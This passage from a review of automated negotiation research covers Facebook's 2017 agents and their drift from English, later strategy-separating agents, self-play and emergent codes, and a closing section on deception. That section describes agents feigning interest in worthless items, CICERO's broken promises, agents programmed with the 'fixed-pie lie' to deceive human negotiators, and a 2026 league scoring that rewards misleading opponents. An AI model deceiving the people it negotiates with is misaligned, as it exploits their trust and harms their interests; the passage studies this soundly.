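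A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On the test dialogues, the imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the reinforcement-learning model 5.86, so by this measure the reinforcement-learning model stayed close to human English. But it practised only against a fixed partner that gave in easily, so it never learned to be less stubborn.

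The June 2017 paper described both the drift and the remedy. The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) reported the story that month without much alarm. Around the end of July, other outlets claimed that Facebook had shut the agents down out of fear. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", according to Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026).

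The researchers changed the training method and continued the work. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson explains that they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and had not set out to study a new language, which people would not understand.

Some of the corrections also went beyond the evidence. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) rightly dismissed the panic but said that the researchers had fixed a software bug. Lewis and colleagues attribute the garbled language to training both agents for reward and don't mention a bug. Kahn calls the garbled lines an efficient shorthand and translates one as a claim to three items, but Lewis and colleagues neither translate the lines nor test whether the repetitions carried meaning. A private code is possible, since agents in other experiments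 have developed simple signals to coordinate their actions. A researcher could test for one by checking whether the number of repeated words changed with the number of items an agent wanted.

### Learning what to say separately from how to say it

The safeguards limited the drift but did not remove its cause, which was that the same parameters determined both what the agent demanded and how it worded the demand. An update meant to improve the strategy could therefore also damage the English. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, separated strategy from wording by having the agent choose a code for its next move before it wrote the message.

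Yarats and Lewis derived the codes from the human dialogues, with 50 for each collection of items. They trained a model to assign each message a code that helped predict the reply and the eventual deal, but not the words of the message itself. Messages with the same effect could therefore share a code. For example, asking for the hat and one book could have the same code as offering the other side everything else. A second model learned to turn a code into a sentence that fitted the conversation. During reinforcement learning, they changed only the part that chose the code, so the agent could become tougher without its English getting worse.

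The codes also improved rollouts. If ten candidate messages all paraphrase the same proposal, the agent learns little from simulating them. The new agent picked a different code for each candidate, so it compared different proposals. This raised its average score from 6.57 to 7.36 against an opponent that used ordinary rollouts. Training only the choice of code also reduced the share of dialogues in which the agent repeated a message to 1%, compared with 12% for an agent trained in the earlier way.

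Yarats and Lewis also ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, pairing each participant with an agent or another person. The participants rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Negotiator | Average score | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word model | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Model with codes | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Word-by-word model with reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Model with codes and reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
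| Word-by-word model with rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Model with codes and rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The codes improved both measures in every comparison, but rollouts raised the score more. Rollouts added 1.69 points to the word-by-word model, while the codes added 0.46 to the model with rollouts. The paper gives no agreement rates for these conversations, so it doesn't show whether the stronger agents still led people to quit without a deal.

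### Haggling over real advertisements

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explicitly separated the choice of strategy from the generation of language. The researchers also wanted richer conversations than the task of dividing books and hats had produced, so they took 1,402 Craigslist advertisements and had Mechanical Turk workers haggle over the items as buyers and sellers. Their dataset, CraigslistBargain, has 6,682 dialogues, with about twice as many words per turn as the books-and-hats dataset. Workers praised the goods, offered free delivery and appealed to sympathy.

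Both sides saw the listing price, which was the seller's target, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. He and colleagues set each side's utility at 1 for its own target and 0 halfway between the two targets. In one dialogue, a television was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $192, so the halfway point was $233.50. The two sides settled on $225, worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller. One side's gain is always the other's loss in this scoring, so the agents could not find trades that helped both, whereas they could with the books and hats.

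The agent had three parts. A parser used simple rules to reduce each message to a "dialogue act", such as propose(price=150). A manager chose the next act. A generator found a human message that had served the same purpose in a similar conversation and filled in the new price. Because reinforcement learning changed only the manager, it could not make the English ungrammatical. A designer could also set prices by rule, for example by splitting the difference between the latest proposals.

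He and colleagues had people negotiate with the agents and rate how human their partner's behaviour seemed, from 1 to 5. In training, a failed negotiation was worth −1. The published utilities must have been calculated without failures, since an agent that failed 78% of the time could not otherwise average 1.00. The last column includes the failures.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Agreement rate | Utility in deals | Utility with failures at −1 |
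|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Words, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Words, trained for utility | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Acts, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Acts, trained for utility | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| Acts, imitation with price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |

Separating strategy from wording improved the agents' language. In the word-based agent trained for utility, the three most common sentences made up 81.6% of all messages, and people gave it the lowest rating of the agents compared. But He and colleagues trained that agent without the 2017 method's updates on human dialogues, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage over the full method.

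Even with the separation, the act-based agent trained for utility picked a price and kept repeating it, because its simulated partner usually agreed after a few repetitions. When it bargained with people, it scored lower on utility than any other agent in the table. The best result came from the agent that imitated people's acts and followed a hand-written rule for making small compromises.

### CHAI and the arrival of language models

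A simulated partner that gives in too easily is a problem for any agent that practises against it. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by using offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded conversations instead of practising. Its agent, a seller in CraigslistBargain, also used GPT-2, a language model that had already learned English from a large amount of general text.

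One agent uses a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Craigslist dialogues, with blanks in place of prices. At each turn, GPT-2 drafts five replies, and the agent combines each with five possible prices to get 25 candidates. A second network estimates Q for each candidate, which is the total reward the agent can expect after sending it. The agent usually sends a candidate with a high Q but sometimes tries others for variety.

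To learn Q, the network goes through the recorded conversations and moves its estimate for each message towards:

r + γ × E[max Q(next situation, candidate reply)]

Here *r* is any immediate reward, γ is a discount factor, and E is the average over the buyer's possible replies. The value of a sale therefore spreads back from the end of a conversation to the messages that led to it. Most possible sentences never appeared in the network's training data, so it may greatly overrate some of them, and taking the maximum would select those. Verma and colleagues reduced this risk by considering only replies that GPT-2 had drafted.

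The agent's reward for a sale was 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the listing price, and its reward was −20 if the talks ended in rejection. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for a phone listed at $135. The agent receives 7.4 if it accepts. If it holds out for the full price, it receives 10 if the buyer agrees and −20 if the buyer rejects it, so holding out has the higher expected reward only if the chance of agreement is above 91%. If the reward for failure were zero, the threshold would be 74%. The penalty therefore discourages the stubbornness that had driven people away from earlier agents.

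Verma and colleagues tested three versions of CHAI against five simulated buyers based on He and colleagues' agents. The versions differed in how they guarded against overestimating the value of a message. Verma's team measured revenue as a share of the listing price and counted failed talks as zero.

| Seller | Sales | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, best version | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| Act-based agent trained for long dialogues | 80.4% | 0.66 |
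| Deal or No Deal agent with reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 without Q | 32.9% | 0.21 |

CHAI made significantly more sales than the best earlier agent, but the difference in revenue was not significant. The comparison with GPT-2 alone shows the benefit of Q more clearly, because both sellers used the same language model. In one conversation, a human buyer offered $3,000 a month for a flat listed at $3,395, and GPT-2 alone then asked for only $2,200.

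Sixteen people also negotiated twice with each of three agents. On average, they rated CHAI's conversation 15.8 out of 20, compared with 12.8 for GPT-2 alone and 11.3 for the utility-trained agent from He et al. These ratings don't show whether CHAI got better prices from people. The utility-trained agent was a weak baseline, since it had earned much less in the simulations than the version trained for long dialogues.

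In 2017, a network had to learn both English and bargaining strategy from fewer than 6,000 short dialogues. CHAI used GPT-2, which could already write English, so Verma and colleagues could use bargaining dialogues mainly to learn which replies led to good sales. Later language models could negotiate from written instructions, without any training on bargaining dialogues, and teams in ANAC's 2026 human-agent league could build an agent that way. Rollouts remained useful. Liu and colleagues' opponent simulation, described in the section on opponent models, is a similar method that uses a general language model as the simulated partner.

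Language models are also less likely to drift from English while they negotiate, because their parameters normally stay fixed during use. Drift could return if developers train them together for reward. Kahn thinks it quite likely that agents that learn continuously from cooperating with one another would start communicating in ways that people struggle to follow.

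## What do agents learn in self-play, and does it carry over to new partners?

In self-play, an agent practises against a copy of itself, so it can play thousands of games without new data from people. AlphaGo used self-play to become better than any human player at the board game Go, a zero-sum game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, point out that self-play is guaranteed to find optimal strategies in some two-player zero-sum games, given a large enough model and enough computing power. The guarantee no longer holds when an agent has to cooperate with people.

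### Why bargaining is different

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. An optimal strategy in any two-player zero-sum game similarly guarantees a minimum average result, wherever the opponent learned to play.

In bargaining, an agent can guarantee itself only its reservation value. Anything more depends on the partner. Suppose two agents practise the job example together until the candidate always insists on a middle salary with full remote work and the employer always accepts. In a second pair, the employer learns to insist on a low salary with full remote work, and the candidate learns to accept. No agent in either pair could do better with its own training partner. But if the first candidate meets the second employer, both insist, they reach no deal, and each gets 0.3.

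Liu and colleagues prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent in either of their two negotiation games. For any strategy, there is an opponent against which it earns at most 1/M of the best possible reward, where M is the number of messages it could send. For example, a seller might offer a good price only to buyers who send one particular message out of a thousand. That opponent is contrived, but the researchers found a milder version of the problem with ordinary opponents. They gave language models seven instructions, such as to be cunning, desperate or fair, and none worked best against all the others.

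### Agents that invent their own code

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, studied what agents learn to tell each other when they start without any language. Two agents divided up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had private values for them. In different versions, the agents could exchange binding proposals, nonbinding messages made of arbitrary symbols, both, or nothing. Without the proposal channel, each agent still chose a division on its turn, but the other had to decide whether to accept it without seeing it.

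At first, Cao and colleagues limited every game to ten turns. The agent that moved first could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept or get nothing. A person might well have refused, as people do in the ultimatum game. They removed this advantage by drawing a random limit between 4 and 10 turns for each game.

Selfish agents were rewarded in training for their own points, and prosocial agents for the two sides' combined points. The table shows the combined points as a share of the highest possible total. Each range covers the middle half of the results.

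| What the agents could exchange | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Binding proposals | 0.81–0.95 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Free messages | 0.61–0.94 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Both | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.62–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |

Selfish agents learned to bargain with binding proposals. In one game, two agents had to divide five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while the second valued them at 8, 3 and 2. After four proposals, they settled on a split worth 37 points to the first agent and 35 to the second. The highest possible combined score was 77.

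Selfish agents did no better with free messages. They averaged 0.75 with messages and 0.77 with no communication, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes as talk that costs nothing, commits the sender to nothing, and can't be verified. If claiming to love peppers won an agent more peppers, every selfish agent would learn to claim it, and its partner would learn to ignore the claim.

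Prosocial agents have no reason to mislead each other, and they averaged 0.99 with free messages, slightly above the 0.95 they reached without communicating. To find out what the messages meant, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess each agent's values from them. It guessed 81% of the second agent's values correctly but only 26% of the first's, compared with 20% without messages. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the rules did not assign these roles.

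Cao and colleagues conclude that language needs cooperation to emerge. But their agents had no memory of earlier games, and the researchers suspect that selfish agents might use messages more honestly if a partner could punish them later. The experiment also doesn't rule out that selfish agents can use a language that already exists. Facebook's agents learned their language from people who were each trying to maximise their own score.

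The codes depended on the partner. Cao and colleagues also trained one agent with a group of ten, including five prosocial partners that learned to send useful messages. These five had all practised with the same agent, but they used the symbols differently. Between any two of them, the correlation in how often they used each pair of symbols ranged from −0.23 to 0.27. A partner from outside the group would have had no chance to learn any of these codes.

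An agent also did better when it knew which partner it was facing. When a selfish agent used binding proposals and only one of its ten partners was prosocial, it got 0.81 of its own maximum from that partner if the partners were anonymous, and 0.96 if it could tell them apart.

### Practising with a difficult partner

An agent that practises with a model of human behaviour starts with a shared language, but it can still learn to rely on that model's habits. Lewis and colleagues' imitation model gave in too easily, and the agent that practised with it became stubborn. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trace this partly to the data. Most of the recorded conversations end in a deal, so the imitation model rarely walks away. When two copies of the stubborn agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating what they wanted.

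They tried to fix this by changing either the agent's reward or its practice partner. The new reward comes from an economic theory of fairness. If the agent scores *x* and its partner *y*, the reward is:

x − 0.75 × |x − y|

Under this rule, a deal worth 8 points to the agent and 4 to its partner counts as 5, so the agent prefers a deal that gives each side 6. Each agent practiced against the imitation model, an agent already trained to be selfish, or one already trained to be fair. Both sides scored zero if they reached 20 messages without a deal. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six agents over books, hats and balls.

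| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's average | Person's average | Failed negotiations | Agent's average in deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% | 6.54 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% | 6.88 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% | 6.12 |
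| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% | 6.43 |

Training with a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failure rate. That partner often refused to give in, so the agent learned that holding out could leave it with nothing. Training with a fair partner raised the failure rate, probably because it rewarded the agent for being stubborn.

Chawla and colleagues consider the selfish agent trained with the selfish partner the best of the six, but the agents' own scores did not differ significantly. The people negotiating with it benefited most clearly, averaging 6.18 points compared with 4.70 against the standard selfish agent. The fair agents' own scores were about as high, and people liked them significantly more than the selfish ones. There was only one trained agent of each kind, so some of the variation may come from chance differences in training.

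An agent that practised with many kinds of partner might learn to adjust to each. Chawla and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing. They suspect the conversations are too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

### Teaching the partner to push back

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, did let the partner change, by training it on new examples. Their agents played the same game using simple moves such as "propose" and "insist" instead of English. After each round of practice, the researchers looked for conversations in which the agent had made a move to which its partner had assigned a very low probability. An expert took over the partner's side from that point and finished the negotiation. The researchers then added these conversations to the partner's training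 data and retrained it. If the agent kept repeating an unfair demand, the partner could now learn to refuse.

Kwon and colleagues would like the experts to be people, and estimate that 50 people could label 500 conversations in ten minutes. But in the experiment, the expert was a model trained on the full set of human dialogues. The agent and its partner started with a set of conversations that had little variety.

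The new method outscored its partners by more than an agent that alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning did. Its deals were also Pareto-efficient more often than those of an agent trained with reinforcement learning alone. The same pattern held when 101 people negotiated with the agents. However, only the new method had access to the full dataset, through the expert, so the comparison doesn't show whether it used data better or just had more of it. In the simulations, the expert was also the opponent in the final test.

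When Kwon and colleagues started from more varied data, labelling random conversations worked better than labelling the most surprising ones, so the selection method mattered less than it first seemed. Even the expert scored lower than its human partners on average, which suggests that people in the test bargained harder than those in the original dataset.

### Language models practising with themselves

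Liao and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn this game from self-play without any examples from people. They varied how far the players' interests conflicted. If a player's items are worth *X* to it and the other player's items are worth *Y* to the other player, its reward is:

R = X + λY

With λ = 0, the game is the original one. With λ = 1, each player receives the sum of both players' points, and with λ = −1, the game is zero-sum. A deal worth 8 points to one player and 5 to the other gives the first player 8, 13 or 3, respectively.

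In each round, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games with each other. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the conversations with above-average rewards, and repeated the process up to ten times. They also collected 1,175 games between the models and people, who earned 20 cents for each point.

| Game and partner | Score before | Score after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
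| Original, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7% | 96% |
| Original, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13% | 77% |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 7% | 91% |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 33% | 64% |

The gains from self-play carried over to people, although the training used no human conversations. Agreement rates with people were well below those between copies of the model, partly because people made mistakes. In the cooperative game, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round, so more self-play eventually made the model a worse partner for them.

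GPT-3.5 mostly learned to play the game without basic errors. Before training, it made errors such as inventing items, forgetting its own values and breaking the rules in 56% of cooperative games. Afterwards, it made such errors in fewer than 1%. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiation tactics. Without any training, GPT-4 scored 4.3 in the original game and 8.8 in the cooperative one when playing with a copy of itself, so a better model could already do much of what GPT-3.5 had to learn.

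Training on human games gave a similar boost much faster. After training on 300 recorded games between people, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.8 points when it played the original game with people. Two rounds of self-play then raised this average to 5.7, but a third lowered it slightly.

In the zero-sum game, where the theoretical case for self-play is strongest, the model got better at reaching deals with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4. This is consistent with the theory, because a player can guarantee itself zero by never agreeing, and a perfect opponent can stop it from getting more. Optimal play therefore protects an agent from losing but doesn't teach it to exploit a weaker opponent.

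The later agents' scores with people are not much higher than the small 2017 network's, which averaged 5.2 points at best, but comparing scores across experiments is risky. Chawla and colleagues' standard selfish agent used the same method as Lewis and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent, yet it averaged 5.58 points with people, compared with 4.3 in 2017. Differences in participants, pay and rules may therefore matter as much as the change from a small network to GPT-3.5.

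### Competing for a partner

None of these agents had to compete for a partner, but in a market an agent can agree on a price and still lose the deal to a rival. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated freight market, where shippers pay carriers to move goods. Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier at the same time, with six turns for each side. A matching procedure then paired them. Shippers preferred the cheapest carrier they had a deal with, and carriers preferred the shipper paying most. The resulting match was stable, meaning that no shipper and carrier would both have preferred each other to the partners they got.

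The researchers built nine kinds of agent, each in a shipper and a carrier version. Two followed fixed rules, one searched over offers, two calculated the offer with the highest expected value, two imitated one of those calculating agents, and two used reinforcement learning. All nine played on both sides of a balanced market. In the other two markets, the researchers left two agents out of one side, rotating through all 36 possible pairs.

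One of the reinforcement-learning agents had practised against five of the hand-built agents instead of a copy of itself, but it too had never met a rival, and its reward depended only on the price. The other had practised with one or two rivals and lost points if a shipper agreed to a deal and then chose another carrier. The table shows how often six of the carriers found a shipper and their average margin over the route's reference price. A carrier without a match scored zero.

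| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, isolated | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Reinforcement learning, with rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Imitation (ML2) | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Calculation (OPT2) | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| Search | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| Simple rules (R) | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

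When carriers were scarce, the isolated agent beat all eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, it still asked for high prices, but shippers could usually find a cheaper carrier, and its match rate fell to 16%. The search agent also had no model of its rivals, and its match rate fell to 23%.

The isolated agent's average margin held up better than its match rate. At $41, it still ranked fifth of nine, because the agent's few deals were very profitable and an idle truck cost nothing in the simulation. A real carrier pays for its trucks and drivers even when they have no work, so it might prefer an agent that finds more loads.

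The agent trained with rivals kept finding partners, but its training may not be the reason. The two rule-based agents had almost equally steady match rates without any training, and one of them kept its rate steady by charging less than the reference price. As a shipper, the agent trained with rivals earned significantly less than all eight others in two of the three markets. In one traced negotiation, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could afford, and the carrier accepted immediately.

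de Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The agent's inputs included how well its other negotiations were going, but it had only one negotiation at a time in training, so this input never changed. In the tournament, the researchers fixed the input at the same value, and the agent therefore couldn't use its other offers as leverage. They have not yet retrained it with the missing information, so this explanation remains untested.

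The researchers also put nine language models into smaller markets, each alongside OPT2, ML2 and the rule-based agent R. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2, and the other four were inconclusive. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and another four were inconclusive. Two of those wins came from models that often failed to make a deal, since scoring zero was better than R's average loss.

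OPT2 and ML2 were among the strongest carriers, but they ranked only seventh and eighth of nine as shippers in the balanced market. The language models' record against them is therefore less informative about the shipper's role. As a shipper, Llama 3.3 70B earned the highest average profit of any participant, at $1,264 compared with $1,163 for R, although the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a partner in only 2.5% of its negotiations, because it usually took longer than the 90-second limit to reply on the researchers' single workstation.

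These results don't show how the leading language models of 2026 would do. The largest model in the test had 72 billion parameters, and each model received one fixed prompt and played 40 rounds in each role. The only task was haggling over price, with synthetic prices and no human negotiators. All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight-brokering and negotiation software. They disclose this and have published their code and results, so others can rerun the tournament with newer models.

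## Did these agents learn to deceive, and does deceiving pay?

An agent that misstates its preferences can get a better deal, and researchers have built agents that do so successfully against people. It is less clear whether any trained agent discovered deception by itself. Facebook's researchers said in 2017 that theirs had, but they published one example and didn't report how often it happened.

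### Rules that make lying pointless

Whether an agent gains by lying depends partly on the rules. Rosenschein and Zlotkin, whose telephone auction gave carriers no reason to misstate their costs, also looked for rules that would give agents no reason to lie when dividing up work. In one of their problems, postmen can exchange letters at the post office before they set out, and each wants to walk as little as possible.

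Suppose a farm is a four-hour round trip and a shop is a one-hour round trip in the opposite direction. The first postman has letters for both, and the second has one letter for the farm. They divide the letters to maximize the product of the hours each saves, so the first goes to the farm and the second to the shop. The first saves one of his five hours, and the second saves three of his four. Under any other division, one of them saves nothing or loses time.

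The first postman does better if he hides his letter for the shop. Each postman then seems to have only one letter, for the farm, so they toss a coin to decide who delivers both, and each walks two hours on average. The first postman walks another hour to deliver the hidden letter secretly. His expected walk falls from four hours to three, and the second postman's rises from one to two.

A different rule removes this gain. In an all-or-nothing deal, one postman delivers everything and a lottery decides which. If they set the odds to maximise the same product, the first postman's chance of having to go is:

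p = ½ + (c₁ − c₂) / 2C

Here c₁ and c₂ are the hours each would need alone, and C is the time for all the letters together. An honest first postman has a 60% chance of a five-hour walk, so he expects to walk three hours on average. He expects the same if he hides the letter. If the shop were on the way to the farm, lying would hurt him. He would expect two hours if honest and 2.5 if he lied, because he would sometimes have to walk to the shop just for the hidden letter.

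Inventing a letter doesn't help here either. Suppose each postman has only a letter for the farm, and the first invents one for the shop. The lie raises his chance of having to make the trip from 50% to 60%, so even though he can throw the fake letter away, his expected walk rises from 2 hours to 2.4.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, prove that lying never benefits an agent in a concave domain if the deals are all-or-nothing, with a lottery choosing who does all the tasks. A domain is concave if adding a task to a list never creates more work than adding it to a shorter list contained in the first. A postman who invents a letter therefore adds at least as much to his own apparent workload as to the joint one, so he gains no advantage in the lottery. *The case of the lying postman* reports that inventing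 letters never helps when the roads branch like a tree, without loops, but that hiding letters can help when the postmen may agree on other kinds of lottery.

With loops, an invented address can lie on the liar's own best route but off the best joint route. Such an address increases C but not c₁, which lowers the liar's chance of having to go if c₁ is larger than c₂. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that profitable inventions often exist in such domains, and that the liar can find one without knowing everything about the other side's goals. In an earlier paper, *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991), they found profitable lies among agents that move blocks, where one agent's goal can conflict with another's.

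These proofs apply when a fixed rule turns the tasks that agents declare into a deal, and the remedy also requires each side to risk doing all the work. Agents that haggle have no such rule. The agents in the rest of this section bargained without this protection.

### Feigned interest in the 2017 agents

Lewis and colleagues report that their agents sometimes asked for a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up. In the dialogue they published, an agent that used both reinforcement learning and rollouts had to divide four books, two hats and a ball with a person.

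| | Each book | Each hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent offered the ball in return for everything else. The person refused and said the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

Asking for the books may have made the second offer look like a large concession, although the agent gave up nothing it valued. But the person would have got the same 6 points if the agent had asked for only the hats at the start. The feint could have helped by discouraging the person from holding out for one of the hats, a split that would have given the person 8 points and the agent 5, but one dialogue can't show whether it did. The feint was also risky, because the person could have taken the hats and the ball and left the agent with only the books,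 which were worth nothing to it.

The agent never said that it valued the books. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* defines a lie as asserting something that the speaker does not believe to be true, and a demand for books asserts nothing about their value. The only false statement in the dialogue came from the person, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. (The person may have been bluffing or may have misread the values.)

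Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive without human design, by pursuing their goals. They mention "numerous cases" but don't say how many, or how often an agent asked for a worthless item and then kept it. An agent that sometimes misread its own values would also ask for worthless items, and would later give some of them up just because bargaining involves concessions.

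The agents may have copied the tactic from the people in their training data. Lewis and colleagues describe those people as "generally honest" but report no measurement of this, and people often open a negotiation by asking for more than they need. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* cites the same experiment as evidence that agents can learn deceptive behaviour from human negotiators, which is nearly the opposite reading. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how often people feigned interest in the original conversations.

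Lewis and colleagues suggest how a search for reward could produce more deception than imitation does. A model trained to imitate mostly honest people gives a deceptive message a low probability, but an agent that uses rollouts may still choose it if the simulated results are good. However, the agent picks from only ten messages it has drafted itself, so a kind of message it almost never writes would rarely be among them. Reinforcement learning could make such messages more common. Lewis and colleagues don't compare how often the imitation agent and the reward-trained agents feigned interest, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward made feigned interest more common.

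"Deal or No Deal?" also describes deceit as a complex skill that requires hypotheses about the other side's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. But a network can learn behavior that looks deceptive without such hypotheses. If greedy openings tend to come before high scores, reinforcement learning makes them more likely, whatever the partner thinks. With rollouts, the agent chooses a message for its predicted effect on the partner's replies, which is closer to deliberate deception. But the simulation predicts words and a final deal, and the researchers didn't test whether the network also represented the partner's mistaken belief.

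The published evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that the agents sometimes demanded items they didn't need and traded them away, which could mislead a partner. How often they did this, where they learned it and whether it raised their scores remain unknown.

Meta's later agent for the game of Diplomacy, CICERO (2022), is a useful comparison because its designers tried to make it honest. It planned its moves and then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of the human players. In *AI Deception* (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues nevertheless accuse it of premeditated deception. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England protection there. Such cases are easier to judge than feigned interest because researchers can compare each promise with the moves that followed.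 But a broken promise doesn't always show an intention to deceive, since an agent can describe its current plan truthfully and then change it a turn later.

### Misstating preferences to people

Some designers have programmed agents to lie, which makes the effect of lying easier to measure. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) analysed how an agent could gain the most from lying while the other side still considered the deal fair. They found support for a simple method, the "fixed-pie lie", in which the agent claims to want the same things as the other side. The other side then sees no good trades and judges the deal's fairness by the false preferences.

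ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the call for that year's main league, has an example that works the same way. Anna and Bart are dividing a basket of cherries, apples and bananas. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, they might give Anna the cherries and Bart the bananas, and share the apples. If Anna already knows what Bart wants, she can claim to have the same preferences as him and offer him the bananas as a compromise.

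| Deal | Anna gets | Bart gets | Bart thinks Anna gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: Anna takes the cherries and half the apples | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Lie: Anna takes the cherries and all the apples | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Bart sees the second deal as perfectly equal. It is also Pareto-efficient and has the same total value as the first, so neither measure would reveal that Anna had cheated him. But Anna's lie can backfire. Bart believes the bananas are worth as much to her as the rest of the basket, so he might give her only the bananas, leaving her with just 2.

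*Fixed-Pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017) tested this kind of lie against people on the IAGO platform. The lying agent won more points than an honest one, but people still saw it as fair and honest. A second study looked for conditions that would weaken the effect and found it robust. LyingAgent's success in the 2017 human-agent league also suggests that lying can work against people.

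People gave the agent high fairness ratings for the deal they thought they had made, and they might refuse to deal with it again if they learned its true preferences. The lie works only if people believe it. If most agents lied this way, people would have reason to ignore what agents say about their preferences, as with the cheap talk between Cao and colleagues' selfish agents. Honest agents would then find it harder to arrange good trades.

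Users also have to decide whether they want an agent that lies for them. In *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), Mell, Lucas and Gratch had people negotiate with one of four agents, which were tough or fair in strategy and nice or nasty in manner. The participants then said which tactics they would endorse for their own agent. Those who had faced a tough agent were more willing to approve deception.

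Mell and colleagues' result suggests that if people do act more ethically through an agent, they may become less ethical after facing harsh opponents. A market with many tough agents could lead its users to ask for deceptive ones, even if few wanted them at first. The study measured what people endorsed after a short negotiation, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts, or whether they would accept the risk to their reputation when real money was involved.

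### A tournament for misleading agents

In its 2026 main league, ANAC rewarded agents for misleading each other through offers alone. Each agent had to estimate its opponent's utility function, and its score had two parts. The first is its advantage, the utility it gained over its reservation value as a share of the most it could have gained:

advantage = (U(deal) − reservation value) / (highest possible U − reservation value)

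The second is a share of one extra point. ANAC compares each agent's estimate with the opponent's real preferences using Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how many pairs of deals the estimate puts in the right order. It then rescales the result, so that an accuracy *t* of 1 means the order is exactly right, 0.5 means no relation and 0 means the order is reversed. Agent A's share is:

t(A) / (t(A) + t(B))

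If A's accuracy is 0.9 and B's is 0.6, A gets 0.6 of the point and B gets 0.4. A can get the larger share either by predicting B's preferences well or by hiding its own from B, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. An agent without a working opponent model gets none of the point, so MiCRO would get none unless somebody added a model to it.

An agent can gain only a limited amount by hiding its preferences. If A infers B's preferences perfectly and B learns nothing about A's, B's accuracy is 0.5 and A gets two-thirds of the point. To get more, A must lead B to rank A's preferences less accurately than a random guess would.

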